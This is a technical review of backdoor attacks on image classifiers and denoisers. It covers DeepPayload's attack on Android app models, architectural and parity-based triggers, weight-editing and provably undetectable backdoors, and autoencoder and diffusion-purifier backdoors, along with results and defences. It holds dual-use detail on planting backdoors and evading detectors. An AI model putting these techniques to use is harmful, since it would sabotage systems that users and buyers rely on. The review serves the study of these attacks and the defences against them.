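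The rebuilt attack did better on eleven classifiers that Wei and colleagues took from real apps. Its success rate averaged 83.9%, with a low of 63.9% on a banknote recogniser, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.9%. Their own attack reached 96.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. They had an interest in making the older method look weak, but their results show that it needs a well-made detector to keep its loss of accuracy small.

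### The survey of phone apps

To find out how many apps the attack could affect, Li and colleagues collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models in Google's TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite formats. They tried to add the module to all 116. Fifty-four apps (46.6%) still ran normally with the altered model, and the researchers counted these as vulnerable.

That criterion shows that an app accepted a changed model, not that the trigger worked. Li and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack on three apps. A traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "no stopping". A face-recognition app identified a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else. An app that reads banknotes to blind people announced a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

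The 54 apps ranged from a payment app with over 100 million downloads to demonstration programs with a few hundred, and 21 had been downloaded more than 100,000 times. Li and colleagues informed the developers. They also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file, and none flagged them. Most scanners look for suspicious program code, and the attack had changed only the model.

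The attack failed on 62 of the 116 apps. Protection against repackaging, such as a check that the app still carried its developer's signature, stopped it on 34 of them. The other 28 failures came from limits of the prototype. It could not read 18 of the models, eight did not take colour images, and two used an incompatible number format. Li and colleagues expected that an attacker could overcome these limits with more engineering. They also thought an attacker might reach the models in the 34 protected apps by another route.

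### Physical triggers since 2021

Later researchers also simulated variation, but mostly to poison a host during training. Many of them attacked object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) scaled the trigger to the size of the attacked object, so that the model would learn how the trigger looks from different distances. Random disturbances can't cover every kind of light and weather, so they also searched for the disturbances that harmed the backdoor most and trained the model on those.

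In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photographed a mug from many sides and inserted the mug into training images at different sizes and positions. The backdoor succeeded 91.35% of the time, averaged over positions across the image and six attack goals, while a BadNets trigger that always appeared in the same corner during training averaged 20.54%. Size mattered as much as position. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a trigger 50 pixels wide, which succeeded 87% of the time at that size but less than 10% of the time when they shrank it to ten pixels.

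They pasted the mug into their test images digitally, so these figures are more comparable to DeepPayload's results on simulated images than to its results on users' photos. The gap between simulated and real images remains a problem. *BadDet+* (2026) cites 2024 work by Doan and colleagues, who found that attacks trained on synthetic triggers carry over poorly to real traffic signs and responded by adding photos of physical triggers to the training data. DeepPayload's attacker could do the same. Li and colleagues found that increasing the number of trigger photos from five to ten improved the icon detector, but adding more helped little.

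Even a reliable trigger can be hard to control. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger, points out that stickers, traffic cones and similar objects affect every target once in place. A sticker on a stop sign would fool every car running the backdoored model, not only the intended one, and would give investigators a pattern of failures at one location.

### Protection of models on phones

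An older survey, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), covered 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models did not protect them. Many of the rest used weak protection, and even encrypted models were often easy to recover. Wei and colleagues searched another 38,387 apps for their 2025 study and extracted 89 usable models from 66 of them. They don't report how many other apps had protected models, so the two surveys don't show whether protection has improved.

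Developers now have more ways to protect their models, which Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security on mobile devices, sort into four groups: disguising the model's structure, restricting who may run it, running it inside protected hardware, and watermarking it so that the owner can recognise copies. They conclude that these defences still give only partial protection and reduce speed or convenience. But they find that many of the published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how an app is deployed. DeepPayload's main assumption is that the attacker can get an altered model onto the victim's phone.

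A model's protection against tampering can depend heavily on the device that runs it. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found that 368 stored their learned parameters without encryption. On a virtual iPhone whose security they had disabled, they changed 16 bytes in one weight file, which altered the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs. They observed no check of the file while the system was running.

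An ordinary iPhone keeps its system files read-only and verifies them each time it starts, so an attacker would have to defeat that protection before changing a system model. Agyemang and colleagues did not study models inside third-party apps, which were DeepPayload's targets.

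## Backdoors built into a model's wiring or existing weights

TrojanNet and DeepPayload both contain a small network trained to recognise the trigger, but an attacker can build a backdoor without one. If a trigger is simple enough for a fixed calculation to recognise, the attacker can wire that calculation into the host model. The attacker can also change the host's existing weights without changing its wiring.

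### Wiring that survives retraining

A network's architecture determines which operations it performs and how they connect. People often copy an architecture from public code and train it on their own data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the architecture alone, so that it would still work after the victim retrained the model from scratch.

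The trigger is a 3×3-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image. An added connection carries the original image past the convolutional layers to a pooling layer near the end of the network. Fixed arithmetic along this connection detects very bright and very dark pixels close together. The connection adds almost nothing to what the network has computed if there are no such pixels, but a checkerboard makes it add values large enough to outweigh everything else.

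The added branch has no weights, so retraining can't change it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took classifiers with three kinds of backdoor, randomized all their weights, and retrained them on photographs of 12 celebrities. The backdoors from poisoning and weight editing disappeared, but the architectural one still cut accuracy to chance whenever the checkerboard was present. In their example, the retrained network classified every photograph with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

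The attacker couldn't have chosen Will Smith, though. The large values reach the output labels through weights the victim trained, so the label the model outputs depends on that training. In the switch equation, this attacker controls h but not g. A car with such a backdoor would probably misread a stop sign that had the trigger on it, but the attacker couldn't choose what it would read instead. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think a targeted version would need several triggers or wiring that treats the labels differently.

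When the victim uses the delivered model without retraining, the attack works about as well as poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network's accuracy was 80.2% on clean images and 10.0% on triggered ones, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A network without a backdoor got 81.4% and 77.8%, so the checkerboard trigger lowers accuracy slightly by itself.

The backdoor survives retraining only if a path runs from the input to the output with no trainable weights that could cancel the trigger's effect, and if the branch stays inactive while the victim trains the network. If the branch often activates by accident, training will adjust the other weights to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw something like this when they let an automatic search design the architecture, and the networks unlearned almost all of the resulting backdoors within a few passes through the data. *Architectural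 Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes these backdoors as immune to fine-tuning and weight resets.

The survey also describes a newer attack that exploits how servers often process requests from several users in one batch. Malicious wiring can leak one user's results to another or alter them.

The direct link from input to output that makes the attack durable also makes it easier to detect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has such a link. An inspector could easily spot one in a standard network, but would find it much harder in the irregular networks that automatic design tools produce.

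### A trigger made of even numbers

Anyone who looks closely can see a checkerboard trigger. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, used similar wiring with an invisible trigger. An ordinary image file stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and their trigger changes each value by at most one.

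They added the branch to a trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, without retraining it. Deleting the branch would restore the original model, so the backdoor is modular even though its trigger detector is only arithmetic.

Image software usually divides the stored pixel values by 255 before a network receives them. The branch multiplies the results by 10,000, turns them into whole numbers and counts how many are even. About half are even in an ordinary photograph, compared with nearly all in a triggered image. When the count crosses a threshold, the branch adds a large value to the host's features, which changes the prediction. Ma and colleagues give an example threshold of 900 even values out of 1,000.

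A stored brightness value of 116, divided by 255 and multiplied by 10,000, gives 4,549.02, which becomes 4,549, an odd number. If the attacker raises the stored value to 117, the scaled number becomes 4,588, which is even. Each step in brightness adds about 39.2 to the scaled number, so the whole number rises by 39 or 40. Only a step of 39 turns an odd number even, but two steps of 40 never occur in a row. Every stored value that gives an odd number is therefore next to one that gives an even number, so the attacker can make every scaled number in the image even.

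The trigger works well on undamaged files. With the branch attached, the classifier scored 81% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 73% when Ma and colleagues added the trigger to all images of one class, and to 41% when they added it to all images of five of the ten classes. These results are close to the expected accuracies if every triggered image were misclassified, which are about 73% and 40.5%.

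Their result on German traffic signs is harder to interpret. Adding the trigger to one class lowered accuracy by 19 points, from 94% to 75%, but none of the 43 classes in the standard test set makes up close to 19% of the images. Perhaps they used only some of the classes.

### What one level of noise does

Suppose noise now shifts each stored value by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. A third of the values don't change and remain even. A value that does change remains even only if it crosses one of the steps of 40, and these make up 55 of the 255 steps between neighbouring brightness levels. The expected share of even values is then

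1/3 + (2/3) × (55/255) ≈ 0.48

The attacker's adjustments to the image make some levels more common than others, which this estimate ignores. Ma and colleagues' procedure tries raising an odd value before it tries lowering it. Applying that procedure to an image with evenly spread brightness and then adding the noise gives a share of about 0.45 when the software rounds down and 0.43 when it rounds to the nearest whole number.

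All three figures are far below the threshold of 0.9. The noisy image has slightly fewer even values than an ordinary photograph, so lowering the threshold wouldn't make the attack work.

Much less noise would be enough, since by the same calculation the share drops below 0.9 once about one value in eight has moved by a single level. Resizing an image or saving it as a JPEG typically changes far more values than that. Ma and colleagues tested neither, but the trigger seems to work only if the file reaches the model with almost every value unchanged, which would rule out a sticker on a road sign.

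Many applications standardise images before classification by subtracting an average from the pixel values and dividing by their spread. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this can stop the branch from recognising the trigger. They found a workaround for CIFAR-10, but it failed on simpler image collections.

The backdoor would probably also activate by accident. Pure black and pure white both produce even numbers (0 and 10,000), so a scanned page that is four-fifths pure white would reach the example threshold without any trigger.

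Ma and colleagues call the trigger completely undetectable and show that several detectors miss it, including STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with other images and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Blending scrambles the trigger's even brightness values, so the backdoor doesn't fire during the test and the image looks clean. A defender could block the attack just as easily by scrambling those values. A defender could also spot the trigger by charting how often each brightness level appears, because about half of the 256 levels never occur in a triggered image.

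### Editing the weights

An added branch changes the model's architecture, so an inspector can find it in the list of layers. An attacker who edits only existing weights leaves that list unchanged.

Subnet replacement is the weight-editing attack most similar to an attached module, but it replaces part of the host instead of adding to it. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) describe a version in which the attacker overwrites a very narrow slice of the host with a small trigger detector prepared in advance. The attacker has to know the architecture but not the weights, so the same detector should fit any model with that architecture.

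An earlier paper on the same attack, *Subnet Replacement* (2021), considers an attacker who changes the weights in the memory of a device that is already running the model. The model file stays clean, so the buyer would have to compare the weights in memory with the originals to detect the change.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin introduced handcrafted backdoors in 2021. The attacker finds neurons that the host model can do without and edits their weights by hand so that they respond to the trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used this attack as a baseline for their architectural backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the edited model's accuracy was 77.0% on clean images, 4.4 points below an unedited model, and 19.6% on triggered images. When they fine-tuned models on Belgian traffic signs, the handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, while the poisoned one faded slowly and the architectural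 one remained. A more careful attacker might do better, but further training easily removes a backdoor made from a few edited weights.

The trigger can be a person's own face rather than something the attacker adds to an image. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a 2023 attack that changes the last layer of a face recogniser. The altered system either fails to recognise one chosen person or confuses two chosen people with each other, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

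DFBA, which Cao, Jia and colleagues published in 2024 as *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, also edits weights directly and comes with guarantees that certain defences will miss the backdoor. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, object that such guarantees cover only the named defences. They wanted a guarantee that covers every practical detector, including any invented later.

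### What undetectable means

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir made this idea precise in 2022, using a standard method from cryptography. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives an inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector can read every weight and has to guess which it is. The inspector's advantage is

advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

An inspector who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

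A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the advantage shrinks towards zero even for an inspector with unlimited time.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor from anyone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Their method assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, an assumption on which most of cryptography depends. Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights was harder, and they managed it only for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in one of those designs, people without the backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples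 than the backdoor provides.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the results to larger networks and language models, but their method relies on a form of program scrambling that is still far too slow to use.

### A secret direction in a finished classifier

The Sparse Backdoor attack by Choudhary and colleagues targets trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer before. The attacker changes only those layers, making some of their weights respond to a secret direction, a particular combination of a few of the features that the classifier extracts from an image. Random noise in the same weights hides the change. The trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image that shifts its features in the secret direction, which makes the altered layers raise the score of the target label.

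The proof that the backdoor is hidden depends on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA detection. The problem is to tell whether a cloud of random points in thousands of dimensions spreads equally in every direction or is slightly stretched along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the dimensions. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this if the stretch is weak enough. They haven't proved it, but such a method would also solve a problem about finding hidden groups in random graphs that they have long failed to solve.

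The theorem compares the backdoored model with a reference copy, which is the original model plus the noise but without the secret direction. It assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard, that the hidden signal is weak enough relative to the noise, and that the number of altered layers stays fixed. The argument that the reference copy counts as clean also assumes that the original model classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin and that the noise is too small to overturn those decisions. Under these conditions, every efficient inspector's advantage in telling the two models apart shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

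Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three datasets, with ten runs of each combination. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after they fine-tuned the altered layers for 20 passes on a clean set equal to 1% of the training data.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, reference copy | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
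| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
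| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The reference copies of ResNet-18 scored 94.3% on house numbers, while the backdoored models averaged 85.2%, so an inspector could detect many of them by measuring accuracy on clean images. The theorem is consistent with this result because it only describes what happens as layers become ever wider and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. It therefore doesn't guarantee that these backdoors would pass an ordinary acceptance test. The ViT models, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points, would be much harder to catch this way.

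The attack did better against three detectors that use trigger inversion, whose average advantage was 0.12. Across all runs, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference copies. Another detector, UNICORN, flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 reference copies, so it may have detected some difference between them, but too little to be useful.

Part of the attack's success also comes from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial example. On house numbers, the trigger made even the clean ConvNet assign the target label to 28.6% of images.

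The choice of a noisy reference copy matters in practice because a buyer who has the original file can compare it with the delivered one and see that the weights have changed. According to the theorem, the buyer still couldn't tell whether the change adds a backdoor or is only noise. But most buyers wouldn't need to know, since an unexplained change is reason enough to reject the file.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to accept the reference copy because it gives the same answer as the original on every input. Their proof covers only inputs that the original classifies by a clear margin. In their measurements, the two models agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs, depending on the network and dataset. The argument also applies only to detectors that judge a model by its behaviour. A website that distributes models could refuse any file with unexplained noise in its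 last layers, and the theorem doesn't rule out a test for such noise.

It also does not rule out removing the backdoor without finding it. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine cases and hardly affected it in three. A single pass of fine-tuning also restored much of the lost clean accuracy, so a defender could easily think the model was repaired when the backdoor still worked. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into methods that neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

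### Hiding from an inspector with unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a more restricted kind of network. The attacker has to train the model rather than alter a finished one, and puts the backdoor into the random numbers of the first layer before training begins. Everything after that, including the training data, is the same as in honest training.

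The backdoor also has an unusual effect. It is a secret pattern z, and adding z to any input x leaves the model's output M almost unchanged:

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is very small. An ordinary trigger makes a small change to the input that greatly changes the output. This pattern changes the input by much more than the output would suggest. Someone who knows z can produce two clearly different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which could fool a system that searches for matching images. There is no target label, so the result doesn't give an attacker a way to turn a stop sign into a speed limit.

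The theorem requires a first layer of random weights, drawn from a normal distribution and never changed by training, that reduces n input values to a much smaller number, m. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as they are in image files. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that inputs that differ after the first layer also differ at the output. Ordinary classifiers don't do this because they reduce many features to a few labels, so Bogdanov and colleagues instead tested a network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for comparison.

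For networks that meet these conditions, the theorem gives two bounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are

inspector's advantage ≤ √(m/n)

backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The first bound holds for every inspector, however much computing time they have. Strength is the ratio of the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve to the largest difference that remains when someone uses z. The backdoor is useful if this ratio is above 1. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The second bound assumes that certain problems about lattices (grids of points) are hard to solve. New encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption.

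Both bounds improve as the first layer compresses more. At 100-fold compression, the inspector's advantage is at most about 0.1, and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. The clothing network compressed its input only about threefold, from 784 pixel values to 256. At that ratio, the formulas allow an advantage as high as 0.57 and guarantee only a strength far below 1, so the theorem is almost uninformative about the network in the demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact calculation for later.

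The first bound can't get much better, because a quick test achieves an advantage of roughly √(m/n). The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which are slightly smaller on average in a backdoored model than in a clean one.

Their other experiments suggest that the backdoor is very hard to find without already knowing it. In a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the secret pattern produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got down to 0.03. But to reach such small outputs, the researchers had to go beyond the range in which the statistical guarantee holds. They think efficient inspectors would still fail there, but they haven't proved it.

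The theorem applies to an inspector who sees only the finished model. A buyer who can influence how the model is made can guard against this backdoor by choosing the first layer's random numbers, or by having the trainer generate them from a public source that neither side controls. The trainer then can't fit those numbers to a secret pattern, and finding a pattern that fits them afterwards is the problem the theorem assumes is hard.

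An honest trainer could also use the secret pattern z to prove who made the model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by comparing the model's outputs on z and on an image of zeros. Once z is public, anyone can present it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the trainer show that they know z without revealing it.

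## Autoencoders that create triggers or carry backdoors themselves

The triggers described so far are fixed patterns or objects that the attacker chooses once and uses on any image. An attacker can instead use an autoencoder to make a different trigger for each image. An attacker can also put the backdoor in an autoencoder that processes images before they reach a classifier, leaving the classifier unchanged. Neither use involves restoring a damaged trigger.

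### A different trigger for each image

Wang, Xue and colleagues described an attack in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) and named it IsBad in the journal version, *IsBad* (2025). The attacker first adds a visible feature to an image. Wang and colleagues tried three methods: mixing in 20% random noise, colouring the corner points dark red, and colouring the edges dark red. The edge method would trace the octagon and letters of a stop sign in red.

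A denoising autoencoder then rebuilds the image and removes almost all of the red. It does this imperfectly, and the faint difference between the rebuilt image and the original is the trigger. Every picture has its own edges, so every picture gets its own trigger. If I adds the feature and E is the whole autoencoder, the triggered image is

x_p = E(I(x))

and training minimises the average squared difference from the original over the m values in the image:

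L = (1/m) Σ (E(I(x)) − x)²

The loss printed in the preprint leaves out E and compares I(x) with x. The autoencoder can't affect that difference, so training couldn't reduce it. The surrounding text makes clear that the formula above is the intended one.

Training the autoencoder took less than three minutes, on images that did not overlap with the victim's training set. Producing a triggered image took at most 26 milliseconds. The attacker then poisons the victim's training data with some of these images, all given the target label. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's classifier.

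Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and on a set of face images of 155 celebrities. Triggered images made up 10% of the training data. The table gives the ImageNet results. Blend mixes one fixed picture faintly into every image, and SIG adds a wave pattern without changing any labels. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images.

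| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 85.5% | 99.7% | 269 | 0.98 |
| Blend | 85.5% | 98.3% | 468 | 0.84 |
| SIG | 84.8% | 77.7% | 715 | 0.71 |
| IsBad, noise | 85.9% | 99.9% | 246 | 0.73 |
| IsBad, corners | 85.9% | 99.8% | 233 | 0.74 |
| IsBad, edges | 85.8% | 99.8% | 264 | 0.73 |

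On faces, all three versions of IsBad succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.2 points. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was still 94% to 95% on ImageNet and above 99% on faces.

The evidence that the trigger is imperceptible is weaker. A mean squared error of 250 corresponds to a typical change of about 16 levels out of 255 in each pixel value, and on ImageNet the structural similarity is lower than Blend's. Wang and colleagues report no test with human viewers. Someone who saw only the rebuilt photograph might well notice nothing wrong, but comparing it with the original would probably reveal the change.

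The labels could also reveal the attack. The ImageNet training set had about 100,000 images, or 500 per class. Poisoning 10% of it adds about 10,000 images of other things to the target class, making that class about 20 times its normal size. Even at 1%, the target class roughly triples in size, and most of its images are mislabeled. A person who checked that class would notice the wrong labels, however faint the trigger was.

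### What the classifier learns to recognise

Wang and colleagues showed that a trigger works only on the image it was made for. When they took the faint difference from one image and added it to another, the backdoor fired at most 1.5% of the time. Triggers in an earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran were also specific to one image, but that attack trained the trigger generator together with the victim model, so each new victim needed a new generator. IsBad's generator can be reused. An autoencoder trained on faces produced triggers for the ImageNet classifier that succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, although the victim still had to train on images from that autoencoder.

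The leftover red edges may not be what activates the backdoor. All triggered images and no clean ones have passed through the autoencoder, so the classifier may instead have learned to recognise other traces of the autoencoder, such as a slight loss of detail. The three features gave nearly the same image quality and the same success rate, which fits this explanation. The failure of transplanted triggers also fits, because adding the detail missing from one photograph to another doesn't make the second look as if it had passed through the autoencoder.

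Wang and colleagues do not report the simple test of running clean images through the autoencoder without first adding any feature. If those images also activated the backdoor, the visible feature would be unnecessary, and an ordinary denoiser that left similar traces might cause false activations.

IsBad did well against the defences that Wang and colleagues tried. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. After it removed 30% of them, BadNets no longer worked, but IsBad still succeeded on at least 91% of triggered ImageNet images and 81% of triggered faces. STRIP and SentiNet both failed to detect the triggers. This is unsurprising, since STRIP relies on triggers that survive blending with other images and SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's decision, while IsBad's triggers cover the whole picture.

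On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse rated the IsBad models as less suspicious than a clean one. On faces, it flagged the IsBad models as backdoored, but it also flagged the clean model, so it couldn't distinguish the two. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues say that IsBad also evades two further defences, BDMAE and BTI-DBF.

IsBad is only partly modular. The attacker builds the trigger generator separately and can use it against many victims, but keeps it rather than attaching it to the victim's model. The trigger detector is still inside the victim's classifier, which had to learn it from poisoned data. The attacker also needs access to the image file to run each picture through the autoencoder before it is classified.

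### A trigger in image frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. The strength of each wave is its amplitude, and small changes to many amplitudes spread thinly over all the pixels. In *SPD*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this to hide a trigger. An autoencoder writes random numbers, drawn from a particular bell-shaped distribution, into the image's amplitudes.

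The victim model also learns a second, visible backdoor as a decoy. Its triggers are small patches that cover all the classes. Neural Cleanse looks for a label whose reconstructed trigger is unusually small. If every label has a small patch, none stands out, which is probably why the decoys protect the hidden backdoor. But they don't help if an inspector finds one of the patches another way and rejects the model.

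On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the hidden trigger succeeded on more than 99.9% of images, with clean accuracy of 94.4% and 98.6%. The trigger's visibility depends on a setting called α. In the supplement to *SPD*, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that at α = 5 some images show slight disturbances, especially on light backgrounds. They used this value in their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and on larger ImageNet photographs, so their claim that the trigger is invisible needs some qualification.

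The supplement also shows that SPD is much easier to remove than to detect. Yuan and colleagues tested several repair methods using clean images equal to 1% of the data. Neural Cleanse's repair step left the attack success rate at 99.9%, but FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning, cut it to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% on traffic signs.

Yuan and colleagues reply that people repair a model only after detecting a backdoor, because repair makes a model less accurate. Their own results only partly support this, since FT-SAM lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 but slightly raised it on traffic signs. A cautious buyer could accept that loss of accuracy and repair every downloaded model without first testing for a backdoor.

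### An autoencoder with its own backdoor

In IsBad and SPD, the autoencoder is the attacker's tool, and the backdoor is in the classifier. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) puts the backdoor in the autoencoder itself. The model rebuilds ordinary images faithfully, but it turns any image with a coloured square in one corner into an image the attacker chose.

The attacker has to control the training. For most batches of images, training compares the autoencoder's output with the original, as usual. For the rest, the attacker adds the square to the input and compares the output with the chosen image instead. *AS-FIBA* (2024), which attacks a network that restores damaged photographs of faces, combines the two aims in a weighted sum. With A for the backdoored network, x for a damaged photograph, x_clean for the undamaged one, x_b for the photograph with the trigger and x_t for the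 attacker's chosen output, it is

L = λ‖A(x) − x_clean‖ + (1 − λ)‖A(x_b) − x_t‖

Increasing λ improves the restoration of ordinary photographs but makes the backdoor less reliable. In that attack, x_t is a blurred copy of the face, made by shrinking the picture to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again.

Salem and colleagues tested two kinds of target output on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. When the target was one fixed picture, the autoencoder reproduced it almost perfectly. The decoder then needs only a signal of whether the trigger was present. When the target was the negative of the input, the decoder still needed information about the whole image, and the mean squared error was between 0.003 and 0.011.

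The backdoor did little harm to ordinary images. For the negatives of faces, the error on clean images was 0.0031, which was 0.00042 (about 16%) more than that of an autoencoder without a backdoor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this raises the typical error per pixel only from about 5.2% to 5.6% of the brightness range. A user without a clean copy for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

A trigger can be a condition of the radio channel rather than part of the image. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a receiver that rebuilds images from radio signals. It outputs the attacker's picture when the signal arrives under a particular channel condition, and the correct picture otherwise.

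### Installing somebody else's denoiser

Suppose the car's maker downloads a denoiser to clean up camera images before they reach the traffic-sign classifier. If the denoiser has a backdoor like BAAAN's, with a picture of a speed-limit sign as its target, it will turn an image of a stop sign with the trigger into that picture, and the classifier will correctly label it as a speed-limit sign. Inspecting the classifier alone can't reveal the fault, because its weights are clean.

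The denoiser is a module that the owner voluntarily attached to the classifier. Unlike TrojanNet, it does useful work on every image, and nobody can separate its backdoor from its denoising.

Salem and colleagues did not test their autoencoder with a classifier behind it, and anyone who looked at the denoiser's output would notice that the whole picture had been replaced. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a less conspicuous version. When the trigger is present, the denoiser cleans the image as usual but adds a faint disturbance that makes classifiers misclassify it. The trigger is also a faint pattern, which changes each pixel value by at most 15 levels out of 255.

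The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the victim uses. Jiang and colleagues computed the disturbance on one ImageNet classifier, ResNet152, and tested it on three others behind five denoisers. The attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of triggered images, and accuracy on untriggered images was at most 1.4 points lower than with a clean denoiser.

An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any wrong answer. The classifiers also misclassified 28% to 37% of ordinary images, so the success rates may include images they would have got wrong anyway. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers misclassified triggered images that had passed through a clean denoiser, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

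Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) do include that comparison in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, where they attack a network that is itself a security measure. A diffusion model can clean a suspicious image by adding random noise and then removing it step by step, which tends to erase adversarial disturbances. Training one can take weeks on several graphics processors, so people often download one that is already trained.

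The DIFF2 attack begins with a faint pattern that makes a classifier choose the target label. A clean diffusion model would remove this pattern along with the noise, so the attacker trains the model to preserve it while still removing others. In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier gave the target label to 10.4% of triggered images when a clean diffusion model processed them first, about the rate expected by chance, and to 78.4% when the backdoored model did.

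Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the difference. Clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy on images with a standard adversarial disturbance fell from 86.3% to 84.5%. The purifier would still work against everyone except the attacker, so a buyer who tested it against known attacks would conclude that it worked.

DIFF2's success does depend on which classifiers the attacker uses to design the pattern. When the attacker used a small ResNet and the victim used a vision transformer, a quite different kind of network, the success rate was again only 10.4%. Adding a transformer to the classifiers used for the design raised it to 36.5%. The pattern also had to cover the whole 32×32 image. A 16×16 pattern succeeded only about 10% of the time in a test where any wrong answer counted as a success, so DIFF2 suits an attacker who can edit image files better than one who can only use a sticker.

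### What the user can check

Limiting how far the denoiser may change each pixel would stop it from replacing a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, but it doesn't stop DIFF2, an attack whose trigger is already in the input. When Li and colleagues limited the change to 8 levels out of 255, DIFF2 still succeeded on 85.6% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary adversarial images dropped to 33.4% because the denoiser could no longer remove the adversarial perturbations.

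Fine-tuning the denoiser may not help either. Jiang and colleagues trained backdoored denoisers for another 50 passes on a set of clean images 10% the size of the original training set. The denoisers still produced the attacker's chosen picture of a bug almost perfectly when the trigger was present.

Strengthening the classifier works better. Li and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from disturbed images with the correct labels. This cut DIFF2's success rate to between 8% and 12%, but it also made the classifiers less accurate on clean images. An attacker who expected this defence and used a stronger trigger raised the success rate back to between 20% and 37%.

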